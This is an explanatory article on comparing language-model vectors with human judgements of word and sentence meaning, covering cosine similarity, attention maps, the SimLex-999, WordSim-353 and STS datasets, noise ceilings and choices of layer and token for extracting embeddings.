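# Comparing language-model representations with human judgements of meaning: cosine similarity and attention maps

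## Embeddings, cosine similarity and attention: the background

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, most often by predicting the next word or part of a word from those before it. The model represents each piece of text internally as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists compare these vectors with human judgements of meaning. They compute how close the vectors of two words or sentences are, usually with a measure called cosine similarity, and check whether pairs that people rate as alike also have close vectors.

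Other research uses attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each piece of the text when it updates the vector for a given piece. Some people read these maps as explanations of the model's output. Cosines and attention weights are both computed from the model's vectors, and researchers often print both as tables with words along the rows and columns, so newcomers can easily confuse them.

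### Words as vectors

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, now the standard design for large language models. They used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate between English and German. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding. Vectors for whole words, sentences and documents are also called embeddings.

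The simplest embeddings come from counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the method with text from Wikipedia: for every occurrence of a word, they count the words that stand up to four places to its left or right. Five columns of the resulting table look like this:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
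| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is the embedding of one word. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most cells hold zero. Later methods such as word2vec learn shorter vectors with few zeros. Both kinds of embedding are called static because a word has the same vector wherever it occurs.

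Cherry and strawberry have their large numbers in the same columns, and so do digital and information. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth gave the reason to expect this in the 1950s. Their idea, the distributional hypothesis, is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, restate it for tables of counts: if two words have similar rows, they tend to mean similar things. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the word *ongchoi*. A reader who finds it sautéed with garlic or served over rice, and who has met spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

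The hypothesis describes a tendency, and tests give it some support. Turney and Pantel cite a vector system from 2003 that correctly answered 92.5% of the synonym questions from the TOEFL, a standard English test for foreign students. People averaged 64.5% on the same questions. This is a fairly easy test for the vectors, because the synonym only has to be closer to the question word than the wrong answers are. It doesn't show whether distances across the whole vocabulary match human judgement.

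### Layers and the residual stream

A static vector cannot separate the senses of an ambiguous word. For example, *bank* has the same vector whether it means the edge of a pond or a financial institution. Transformers compute contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding text, so each occurrence of *bank* gets its own vector.

The computation starts from the static vector of each token, to which the model adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers follows, from 12 to 96 or more of them by Jurafsky and Martin's account. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

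vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Models also normalise the vectors, a step this equation leaves out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

A word in a sentence therefore has no single embedding. A model with 12 layers yields 13 candidate vectors for every token, counting the one that enters the first layer, and anyone comparing the model with people has to pick one or combine several. Elhage and colleagues believe that the vector at a token's position often holds information about other tokens too, which is partly why they prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding". They also point out that the individual numbers in the vector have no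 privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation also leaves the angle between two vectors unchanged, which is an argument for comparing vectors by angle instead of entry by entry.

A word's vector also depends on which part of the text the model can use. Jurafsky and Martin give two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, "because it was too tired" in one and "because it was too wide" in the other. *It* refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A left-to-right model computes the same vector for *it* in both, because the text up to that point is identical, and only vectors at later positions can reflect the difference. BERT, a transformer that uses context on both sides, can give *it* a different vector in each sentence.

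### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors in the same direction. Vectors inside a language model can score below 0, but vectors of counts cannot, because counts are never negative.

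We can work one case by hand using only the *data* and *computer* columns of the Wikipedia table, which reduces *digital* to (1683, 1670) and *information* to (3982, 3325).

- Dot product: 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325 = 12,254,456
- Length of *digital*: √(1683² + 1670²) ≈ 2,370.9
- Length of *information*: √(3982² + 3325²) ≈ 5,187.7
- Cosine: 12,254,456 / (2,370.9 × 5,187.7) ≈ 0.996

The angle is about 5 degrees, even though the vector for *information* is more than twice as long. The formula divides out length, which can mislead. In the same two columns, *cherry* is (8, 2), only ten occurrences compared with more than seven thousand for *information*, yet the cosine of the two words is 0.90 because their vectors point in roughly the same direction. With all five columns included, it falls to 0.02, while the cosine of *digital* and *information* stays at 0.996 and that of *cherry* and *strawberry*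 is 0.97.

Researchers usually want to ignore a vector's length. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) explains that length often varies with word frequency or the length of the input, for reasons unrelated to meaning. It adds that length can also carry information, such as how informative a word is, which the cosine ignores. Training and the shape of the embedding space distort the cosine in further ways. The cosine is also symmetric, meaning that cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u), so comparing *cherry* to *strawberry* gives the same value as comparing *strawberry* to *cherry*.

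### One attention head, step by step

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. It runs in several parallel units, called heads, each with its own three learned matrices. A head multiplies the running vector at every position by these matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, and takes the content from their values. In the original transformer, the running vector had 512 entries and each query, key and value had 64.

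Suppose a left-to-right model processes the tokens *The*, *chicken* and *slept*, and one head has queries and keys of only four entries. The numbers are illustrative. To update *slept*, the head uses that token's query, (1, 2, 0, 1), and three keys: (0, 0, 1, 0) for *The*, (2, 1, 0, 0) for *chicken* and (1, 0, 1, 1) for *slept* itself.

1. Take the dot product of the query with each key. The scores are 0, 4 and 2.
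2. Divide by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Here √4 = 2, so the scores become 0, 2 and 1.
3. Apply the softmax function: raise e to each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divide each by their total, 11.11. The results, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, are the attention weights.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the sum is (0.58, 3.15).

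One more matrix brings this sum up to the size of the running vector, and the model adds it to the residual stream at *slept*. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The division in step 2 keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. When dₖ is 64, the standard deviation is 8, and the softmax turns a gap of 8 between two scores into a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1. Dividing the scores by √64 reduces that ratio to about 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled scores would make the gradients, which the network uses to learn, extremely small.

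Give *chicken* the query (0, 1, 3, 0), and the same steps complete the head's attention map:

| Position being updated | The | chicken | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| chicken | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| slept | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros come from masking, because a left-to-right model must not use words it has yet to predict. The program sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into 0. The top row would be 1, 0, 0 whatever the vectors contained, since the first token can attend only to itself. This example shows one map, but Vaswani and colleagues' encoder has eight heads in each of six layers and so produces 48 maps for a single sentence.

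### Why an attention weight is not a similarity

The dot product in step 1 is easy to confuse with cosine similarity, which is also calculated from a dot product. Jurafsky and Martin introduce attention through a simplified version in which the head scores two positions by the dot product of their own vectors, and so weights them by similarity. Real heads use separate matrices for queries and keys, so the score between two words can depend on which one supplies the query, whereas their cosine is the same in both directions. In the example, the query of *slept* and the key of *chicken* give a score of 4, while the query of *chicken* and the key of *slept* give 3. Without masking, *slept* would place a weight of 0.67 on *chicken*, and *chicken* would place a weight of 0.42 on *slept*.

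The weights in a row also sum to a fixed total, so each weight depends on the scores of all the words in the row. Adding another word before *slept* whose key gives the same score as that of *chicken*, with everything else fixed, lowers the weight on *chicken* from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the query of *slept* and the key of *chicken* are unchanged. The cosine between two vectors, by contrast, depends only on those two vectors.

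Attention weights also depend on position, through masking and the position information in the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues chose their position signal hoping that heads would easily learn to attend by relative position, and a head that does so can put most of its weight on the preceding token, whatever it is. In later layers, the vectors being attended to already contain information that earlier attention steps added from elsewhere in the text, so the column label *chicken* marks a place in the text more than a word.

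An attention map also leaves out the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. If the value of *chicken* were (0, 0), the map above would be the same, but *chicken* would contribute nothing to the sum. An attention weight measures how much one position draws on another, in one head, for one input. The weight between *doctor* and *nurse*, whether high or low, is not evidence of whether the model represents them as alike.

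### Agreement with people and explanation of an output

Cosines can help test whether a model's geometry matches human judgement. SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. *Vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3. A researcher computes the cosine between the two words' embeddings for each pair, then measures how well the cosines agree with the ratings. Human ratings are the right standard here because the test is meant to measure agreement with people.

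Human opinion is a poor standard for judging whether an attention map tells us why a model produced an output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" after seeing heads whose patterns appeared to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Such an impression can confuse two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A plausible explanation is convincing to people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

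Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their argument implies that if an attention map picks out the words a human reader would have picked, this shows only that the map is plausible.

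*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also describes the opposite mismatch, in which a model answers wrongly but gives an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind the error. Someone trying to find the fault needs that explanation, even if it looks odd.

Researchers have not settled how to test for faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it makes the model's behaviour on similar inputs easier to predict. An observer guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement, because the score depends on the model's actual answers rather than the observer's opinion of the explanation. But the test is weaker than their definition, since an explanation may help someone predict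 what a model will do without describing how the model does it. With attention maps, researchers more often erase the heavily weighted words and check whether the output changes. They have disputed since 2019 how faithful the maps are.

Faithfulness may also be better judged by degree than as a yes-or-no question. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs, and they call for assessing how faithful a method is on particular tasks and models. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness tests as an open problem, because their conclusions can change from one task or model to another.

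## Choosing the human judgements

How well a model's cosines match human judgements can depend heavily on which set of judgements a researcher chooses. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) tested one model that performed well on an older set of word pairs but came last of all the models on their new set. The two sets differ mainly in the question the raters answered. Other sets differ in the form of the answer, which may be a number or a choice.

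### Ratings and choices

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how alike two words are on a numerical scale, then average their ratings. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues recruited 500 native English speakers, who each rated 119 word pairs on a slider from 0 to 6.

People use such scales differently. Each of the 500 raters judged 119 pairs, 20 of which were the same for everyone. On those 20, the average scores of 32 raters were more than one point above or below the overall mean, so Hill and colleagues shifted those raters' scores by one point to compensate. This cannot correct for raters who avoid the ends of the scale or whose standards change over time. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) add in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* that raters contradict themselves and each other, and that a scale with few steps hides small differences.

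Forced choices avoid the scale altogether. Suppose one rater would give *car* and *bus* a 5 and *car* and *road* a 3, while a stricter rater would give them 3 and 1. Asked which word is closer to *car*, both choose *bus*. Researchers use three main formats:

- In a triplet task, the rater sees an anchor and two other items and picks the one closer to the anchor. Each answer yields one comparison between two pairs.
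- In an odd-one-out task, the rater picks the item that fits least well with the other two. The remaining pair must be closer than either pair containing the odd one, so each answer yields two comparisons.
- In best-worst scaling, the rater sees several pairs, usually four, and picks the most and the least related. This settles five of the six possible comparisons among four pairs.

Best-worst choices convert easily into scores. A pair's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as most related minus the share in which they picked it as least related. If a pair appears 16 times and raters pick it 9 times as most related and once as least related, it scores (9 − 1)/16 = 0.5, or 0.75 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1.

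A single triplet answer shows which of two words a rater considers closer in meaning to a third, but not how much closer. The split among raters gives some indication of that difference. In *The Three Terms Task* (Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 24 people judged *calculator* closer than *chopstick* to *abacus*, but only 21 of 36 judged *denim* closer than *pant* to *jean*.

Forced choices remove differences in how people use rating scales, but people may still disagree about meaning. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or images was more similar. When exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they agreed 52.8% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.528 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.056, where 1 means perfect agreement. The materials probably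 explain much of the disagreement, because Li and colleagues formed their pairs by shuffling a word list, so many questions must have asked people to choose between two pairs of unrelated words.

### Similarity and relatedness

Similar things are alike in kind, as a car and a bus are. Similar pairs are also related, but many related pairs, such as a car and a road, go together without being similar. The distinction also applies to sentences. *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of sentence pairs in 13 languages, gives the example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon", which are closely related but would score low for similarity.

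What raters measure depends on their instructions. Raters for WordSim-353, an older set of 353 word pairs, gave a "similarity score", but the scale ran from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10 for "VERY closely related". They were also told to treat antonyms as similar. The SimLex-999 instructions presented *cup* and *mug* as synonyms and *car* and *tyre* as related but not similar, and reminded raters of the difference. *Coast* and *shore* score about 9 in both datasets, but *clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999. The antonyms *smart* and *dumb* score 0.60 in SimLex-999.

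To isolate the effect of the instructions, Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues (2009), in *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches*, had already split the pairs into a similarity subset and a relatedness subset, with the unrelated pairs in both. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 in the similarity subset but only 0.38 in the relatedness subset. *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability* (Kliegr and Zamazal, 2018) provides ratings of the same pairs under three guidelines, which can be used to repeat the comparison.

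The difference between similarity and relatedness matters for language models because they learn from which words occur together, as *coffee* and *cup* do. A model could score well on WordSim-353 without distinguishing similar words from words that are only related. A test of similarity needs pairs that are strongly related but dissimilar, and SimLex-999 has many.

Some datasets let raters decide what counts as close in meaning. Borghesani and colleagues asked only which word was "closer in meaning" to an anchor word. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people chose *meow* over *rat* when the anchor was *cat*. A model that picks *rat* is marked wrong on this item, although a rat is more similar to a cat than a meow is.

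### Seven widely used datasets

| Dataset | Material | What raters judged | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 353 word pairs | closeness, mostly relatedness | 0 to 10 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 word pairs | similarity | 0 to 6, published as 0 to 10 |
| STS Benchmark | 8,628 sentence pairs | how nearly the sentences mean the same | 0 to 5 |
| SICK-R | about 10,000 sentence pairs | relatedness | 1 to 5 |
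| STR-2022 | 5,500 sentence pairs | closeness in meaning | most and least related of four pairs |
| Three-terms task | 10,107 word triplets, 2,555 with human answers | which word is closer to the anchor | one of two |
| THINGS odd-one-out | photographs of 1,854 objects, 4.70 million choices | which object is the odd one out | one of three |

WordSim-353 is small and had few raters. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs and 16 rated the other 200. R Documentation's *WordSim353* lists only 351 pairs because it omits one trivial pair and the second occurrence of *money* and *cash*.

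SimLex-999 has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Hill and colleagues took 900 of the pairs from a free-association experiment, in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, and made the other 99 by pairing words at random. After exclusions, each pair had ratings from at least 36 people. The words appear without a sentence, so the raters had to choose a sense for each ambiguous word, and a contextual embedding of the word alone may reflect a different sense.

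The STS Benchmark, which Cer and colleagues assembled in 2017, draws on news headlines, image captions and forum posts from earlier competitions. Abdalla and colleagues object to the labels on the competitions' scale. Level 2 means that two sentences are not equivalent but share some details, and level 1 means that they are not equivalent but are on the same topic. Raters may struggle to tell these levels apart, and both descriptions bring relatedness into a scale meant for similarity. Abdalla and colleagues see the same mixture of relatedness and similarity in SICK, which Marelli and colleagues released in 2014. (The R in SICK-R stands for relatedness.) SICK also has labels for whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Its sentences come from descriptions of images and videos, so they cover a narrow range of subjects.

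Abdalla and colleagues built STR-2022 to avoid such labels. They used best-worst scaling and told raters to rely on their intuition. The dataset's main weakness as a test is that a crude measure, the proportion of words two sentences share, correlates with the human scores at 0.57. Researchers should report this baseline beside any model's result.

For the three-terms task, at least 17 people judged each of the 2,555 triplets. Borghesani and colleagues generated the triplets with a program that used static word embeddings, and some are odd, such as the one for judging whether *pharmacy* or *lump* is closer to *bag*. They also favoured triplets on which 14 sets of static embeddings disagreed, so a model's accuracy here may differ from its accuracy on ordinary vocabulary. Linhardt and colleagues found that many language models match the majority's choice about as often as individual people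 do.

The THINGS choices come from 12,340 people. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) told them to focus on the object but did not define the odd one out (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*). The raters saw photographs, so colour and shape influenced their choices. A language model that receives only the objects' names lacks that information. The task also works with words. In *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence*, people chose the odd one out from triplets such as *green*, *envy* and *unripe*.

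The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the choices and used it to estimate the similarity of every pair. The full THINGS similarity table contains these estimates, so comparing a language model with it does not compare the model directly with people's choices.

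### Asymmetry and context

The rating datasets store one number for each pair of words, regardless of their order. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that order affects judgements of similarity. People prefer the statement "North Korea is like China" to "China is like North Korea", and they give a higher similarity rating when the less prominent country comes first.

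Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

s(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only)

where f measures how much a group of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. People asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose that someone knows four features common to both countries, six of China alone and two of North Korea alone, that f simply counts them, and that θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

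He also showed that similarity judgements depend on the alternatives. When people were asked which country was most similar to Austria, they most often chose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary. People seem to have grouped the countries by politics in the first case and by geography in the second.

A cosine cannot reproduce either effect if each word keeps one vector. The cosine of a pair is the same in both orders, even if people rate the pair 7 in one order and 5 in the other. Replacing Poland with Norway also leaves Austria's cosines with Sweden and Hungary unchanged, so their ranking stays the same.

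Researchers can collect ratings in both orders and average them. The test then covers only the part of human similarity judgements that doesn't depend on order, which is reasonable if the researchers say so. They can also fix the context. *Comparing in context* (Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd et al., 2022) used ratings by 365 people, each of whom compared words within a single category such as clothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, *coat* and *jacket* averaged 6.44, *coat* and *gloves* 3.28, and *hat* and *overalls* 1.47. *Hat* and *overalls* might well have seemed more alike if the list had also included vehicles and vegetables.

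Researchers can also change the measure. Apallius de Vos and colleagues replaced the dot product u · v with uᵀDv, where D is a matrix learned from human ratings, and fitted a separate D for each category. They required D to be symmetric, so swapping the words doesn't change the score. Without that requirement it could, much as separate query and key matrices make attention directional. Researchers could also use conditional probabilities, because the chance of finding *pie* near *cherry* differs from the chance of finding *cherry* near *pie*. But these probabilities track relatedness more than similarity.

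### Agreement among raters and the noise ceiling

Because people disagree, an average from a limited number of raters contains some chance variation, and no model can be expected to match it exactly. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could reach. One way to find it is to divide the raters into two random halves and see how well their averages agree. Suppose that 20 people rate five pairs, with these illustrative results:

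| Pair | First ten raters | Rank | Other ten raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, couch | 9.4 | 1 | 9.0 | 2 |
| cup, mug | 9.1 | 2 | 9.3 | 1 |
| car, bus | 6.2 | 3 | 5.8 | 3 |
| car, road | 2.1 | 4 | 1.2 | 5 |
| coffee, cup | 1.5 | 5 | 1.9 | 4 |

1. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here it gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.
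2. Adjust for the number of raters. The 0.80 describes averages over ten people, and averages over all 20 are steadier. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives 1.6/1.8 = 0.89.
3. Take the square root. A model that matched the true averages perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at about √0.89 = 0.94, which is the noise ceiling.

In practice, researchers use far more pairs and repeat the split many times. Steps 2 and 3 are approximations when the correlation uses ranks. Abdalla and colleagues averaged the correlation over 1,000 splits of the STR-2022 data and got 0.84, which implies a ceiling of about 0.96. The true ceiling may be lower, because both halves contained judgements of the same groups of four pairs, so any effect of the grouping would make the halves look more consistent.

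Researchers often treat the agreement between individual raters as the ceiling for a model's score, which sets it too low. On WordSim-353, two raters correlate at 0.61 on average, and one rater correlates with the average of the others at 0.76. Hill and colleagues noted that a model had already reached 0.71, and took this as a sign that the dataset left little room to measure improvement. But the model was compared with the average of at least 13 people, which is much more reliable than one person's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two raters. With k = 13 and r = 0.61, the reliability is 0.95, and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.98. By the same reasoning, the agreement of 0.67 between SimLex-999 raters is not a limit on models either. The calculation assumes that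 raters differ by chance. If groups of raters have different ideas of similarity, the average may not match anyone's view.

For choices, the ceiling depends on whether the model has to predict individuals or the majority. Hebart and colleagues gave the same triplets to many people and recorded how often they made the most common choice, so if 24 of 40 people pick the same object, that triplet contributes 60%. The average was about 68%, compared with a third for random guessing. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't predict individual choices more accurately than that. People who saw a triplet twice repeated their own choice 86% of the time. They may have remembered some answers, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

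In the three-terms task, individuals match the majority 82% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues score models against the majority vote, so a model could in principle score higher than a typical person.

### Test sets in the training data

All seven datasets are public, and WordSim-353 dates from 2002, so the web text used to train a model may include their scores. The risk is greatest when a researcher prompts a model to rate a pair, because the model may reproduce a memorised score. It is less clear that memorising scores would change the angle between two word vectors.

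Encoders, the models that turn a whole text into one embedding, raise a more direct problem. The STS Benchmark comes with 5,749 training pairs, and an encoder trained on them has learned from the same kind of rating that the test uses. Its score shows how well it learned the task, not whether a model trained only to predict text organises meaning as people do. STR-2022 also takes 250 of its pairs from the STS data and 750 from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that developers often use to train encoders. An encoder may therefore have trained on these sentences even if it never had access to the new scores. The documented overlap does not show how much any model's score has risen as a result.

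A researcher can check for memorisation by giving a model the first rows of a dataset and seeing whether it continues them correctly. Collecting new judgements is a stronger safeguard. Li and colleagues took words from SimLex-999, discarded the published scores and formed new pairs, so a model had no old ratings to memorise. The low agreement in their study shows the drawback of forming pairs at random, so new pairs should range from unrelated to nearly synonymous.

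## Extracting vectors from a model

With the human judgements chosen, a researcher has to decide which of the model's many vectors to compare with them. The choice can change the result completely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, extracted sentence vectors from one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, in many different ways. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the human scores in the STS Benchmark. Some of their results were:

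| Vector for the sentence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| average over all tokens and all layers | 0.11 |
| last token, last layer | 0.46 |
| weighted average of tokens, last layer | 0.58 |
| average of attention values, layers 20 to 27 | 0.63 |
| sentence entered twice, average over the second copy | 0.72 |
| last token, after a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 0.75 |
| attention-weighted values at the last token, same prompt | 0.77 |

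### Generative models, encoders and contrastive training

A generative model learns to predict the next token without being trained to compare texts. It is therefore the right kind of model for testing whether prediction alone leads to a human-like organisation of meaning.

Most encoders have had contrastive training, which acts on the cosine directly. Each training step uses a batch of matching pairs of texts:

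1. The model turns every text into a vector.
2. The program computes the cosine of each text with its own match and with the matches of the other texts in the batch.
3. It divides the cosines by a small number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax, which gives each candidate a probability of being the right match.
4. It adjusts the model to raise the probability of the true match.

For text i, with vector hᵢ and matching vector hᵢ⁺, training minimises the loss

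lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates in the batch. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.80 with its match and 0.78 and 0.30 with two other texts, and τ is 0.05, the value in *Causal2Vec* (2025). The true match gets a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If training lowers the 0.78 to 0.60, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. Adding 0.1 to all three cosines would leave the loss unchanged. The training therefore teaches the model which cosines should be higher than others, without fixing what a cosine of 0.8 means.

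The matching pairs can come from people or from the model itself. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) pass the same sentence through the model twice with dropout, which switches off a different random part of the network each time, and treat the two vectors as a match. They found that this spreads the vectors of different sentences over more directions while keeping matching ones close. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) compares this approach with training a model to reconstruct a sentence from its vector, which lacks this direct effect because the loss never involves the cosine between two sentences.

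The training pairs also determine which texts the encoder gives similar vectors. *Causal2Vec* uses search queries paired with relevant passages. A question and its answer are related but not similar, so an encoder trained on such pairs may do better on ratings of relatedness than on SimLex-999, which rates similarity.

### The layer

In a generative model, the last layer's vectors serve to predict the next token, which can make them a poor guide to meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end by saying that something "was done". Just before *done*, the model's predictions for the next word are much the same in both, so the two vectors may be close although the sentences mean different things.

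In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They suggest that the middle layers have discarded superficial detail but still hold most of the useful information. For ratings of sentence similarity, the best layer may be later. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that, in tests of three models with prompts, the last layer was never the best and the second-to-last was usually the best or close to it.

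For single words, the best layer can be much earlier. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, compared all 24 layers of GPT-2 with several sets of human ratings. Layer 3 agreed best with SimLex-999, layer 8 with the similarity subset of WordSim-353, and layer 2 with its relatedness subset. They also tested the vector one token before the word, where the model is still predicting it. Those vectors agreed less well with human ratings (0.12 against 0.56 on SimLex-999) and on most tests did best at layer 23. This fits the idea that a position's vector represents its own word in early layers and increasingly the next word in later ones.

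No layer is best for every model and dataset, so researchers often try them all and report the highest score. That score is slightly too high because the layer came first partly by chance. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their layers on data they did not use for the final test.

### The place within the layer

Researchers can take vectors from each layer's attention output, its feed-forward output, or the residual stream, which is the running sum to which both outputs are added. Linhardt and colleagues recorded all three. Agreement with human choices varied least across layers in the residual stream and most in the attention outputs. The residual stream also often had the highest agreement, and when it did not, a single attention layer usually did. Its stability is unsurprising because each layer changes only part of the running sum. A step's own output is better for studying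 what that step contributes.

Zhang and colleagues argue for another source, the value vectors that attention heads combine. Without a prompt, averaged values scored 0.63 on the STS Benchmark, while hidden states (their term for the residual stream) averaged in a similar way scored 0.12. But a weighted average of last-layer hidden states reached 0.58, and with the one-word prompt, values scored 0.77 and hidden states 0.75. For this purpose, the prompt made more difference than where in the layer the vectors came from.

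### Split words and context

BERT splits *hitchhiking* into *hitch*, *hi* and *king*, but a researcher needs one vector for the whole word. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) compared three ways to get one. For pairs of split nouns with a single sense, BERT's cosines correlated with the reference scores at 0.43 when the researchers averaged the pieces' vectors, 0.40 when they weighted each piece by its length, and 0.26 when they kept only the longest piece. Averaging worked best overall. The reference scores came from WordNet, a database of word senses, and agree only moderately with human ratings (0.55 for the nouns in SimLex-999). In a left-to-right model, using the last piece alone is also reasonable, because its vector can contain information from all the earlier pieces.

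Garí Soler and colleagues also found that two split words tend to have a higher cosine than two whole words, even when the pairs are equally similar by the reference scores. Pairs of rare words would therefore rank too high in a dataset that mixes split and whole pairs. This matters little for SimLex-999 because BERT leaves both words whole in 96% of its pairs.

Researchers must also choose whether to enter each word in a sentence or alone. Garí Soler and colleagues compared vectors averaged over ten sentences with vectors for the word alone. For rarer unsplit nouns with several senses, BERT's correlation was 0.36 with the sentences and 0.14 without them. For those with one sense, XLNet's correlation was almost the same with the sentences (0.59) as without them (0.58). Derby and colleagues averaged over as many as 500 sentences per word, which turns the contextual embeddings into a single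 static one.

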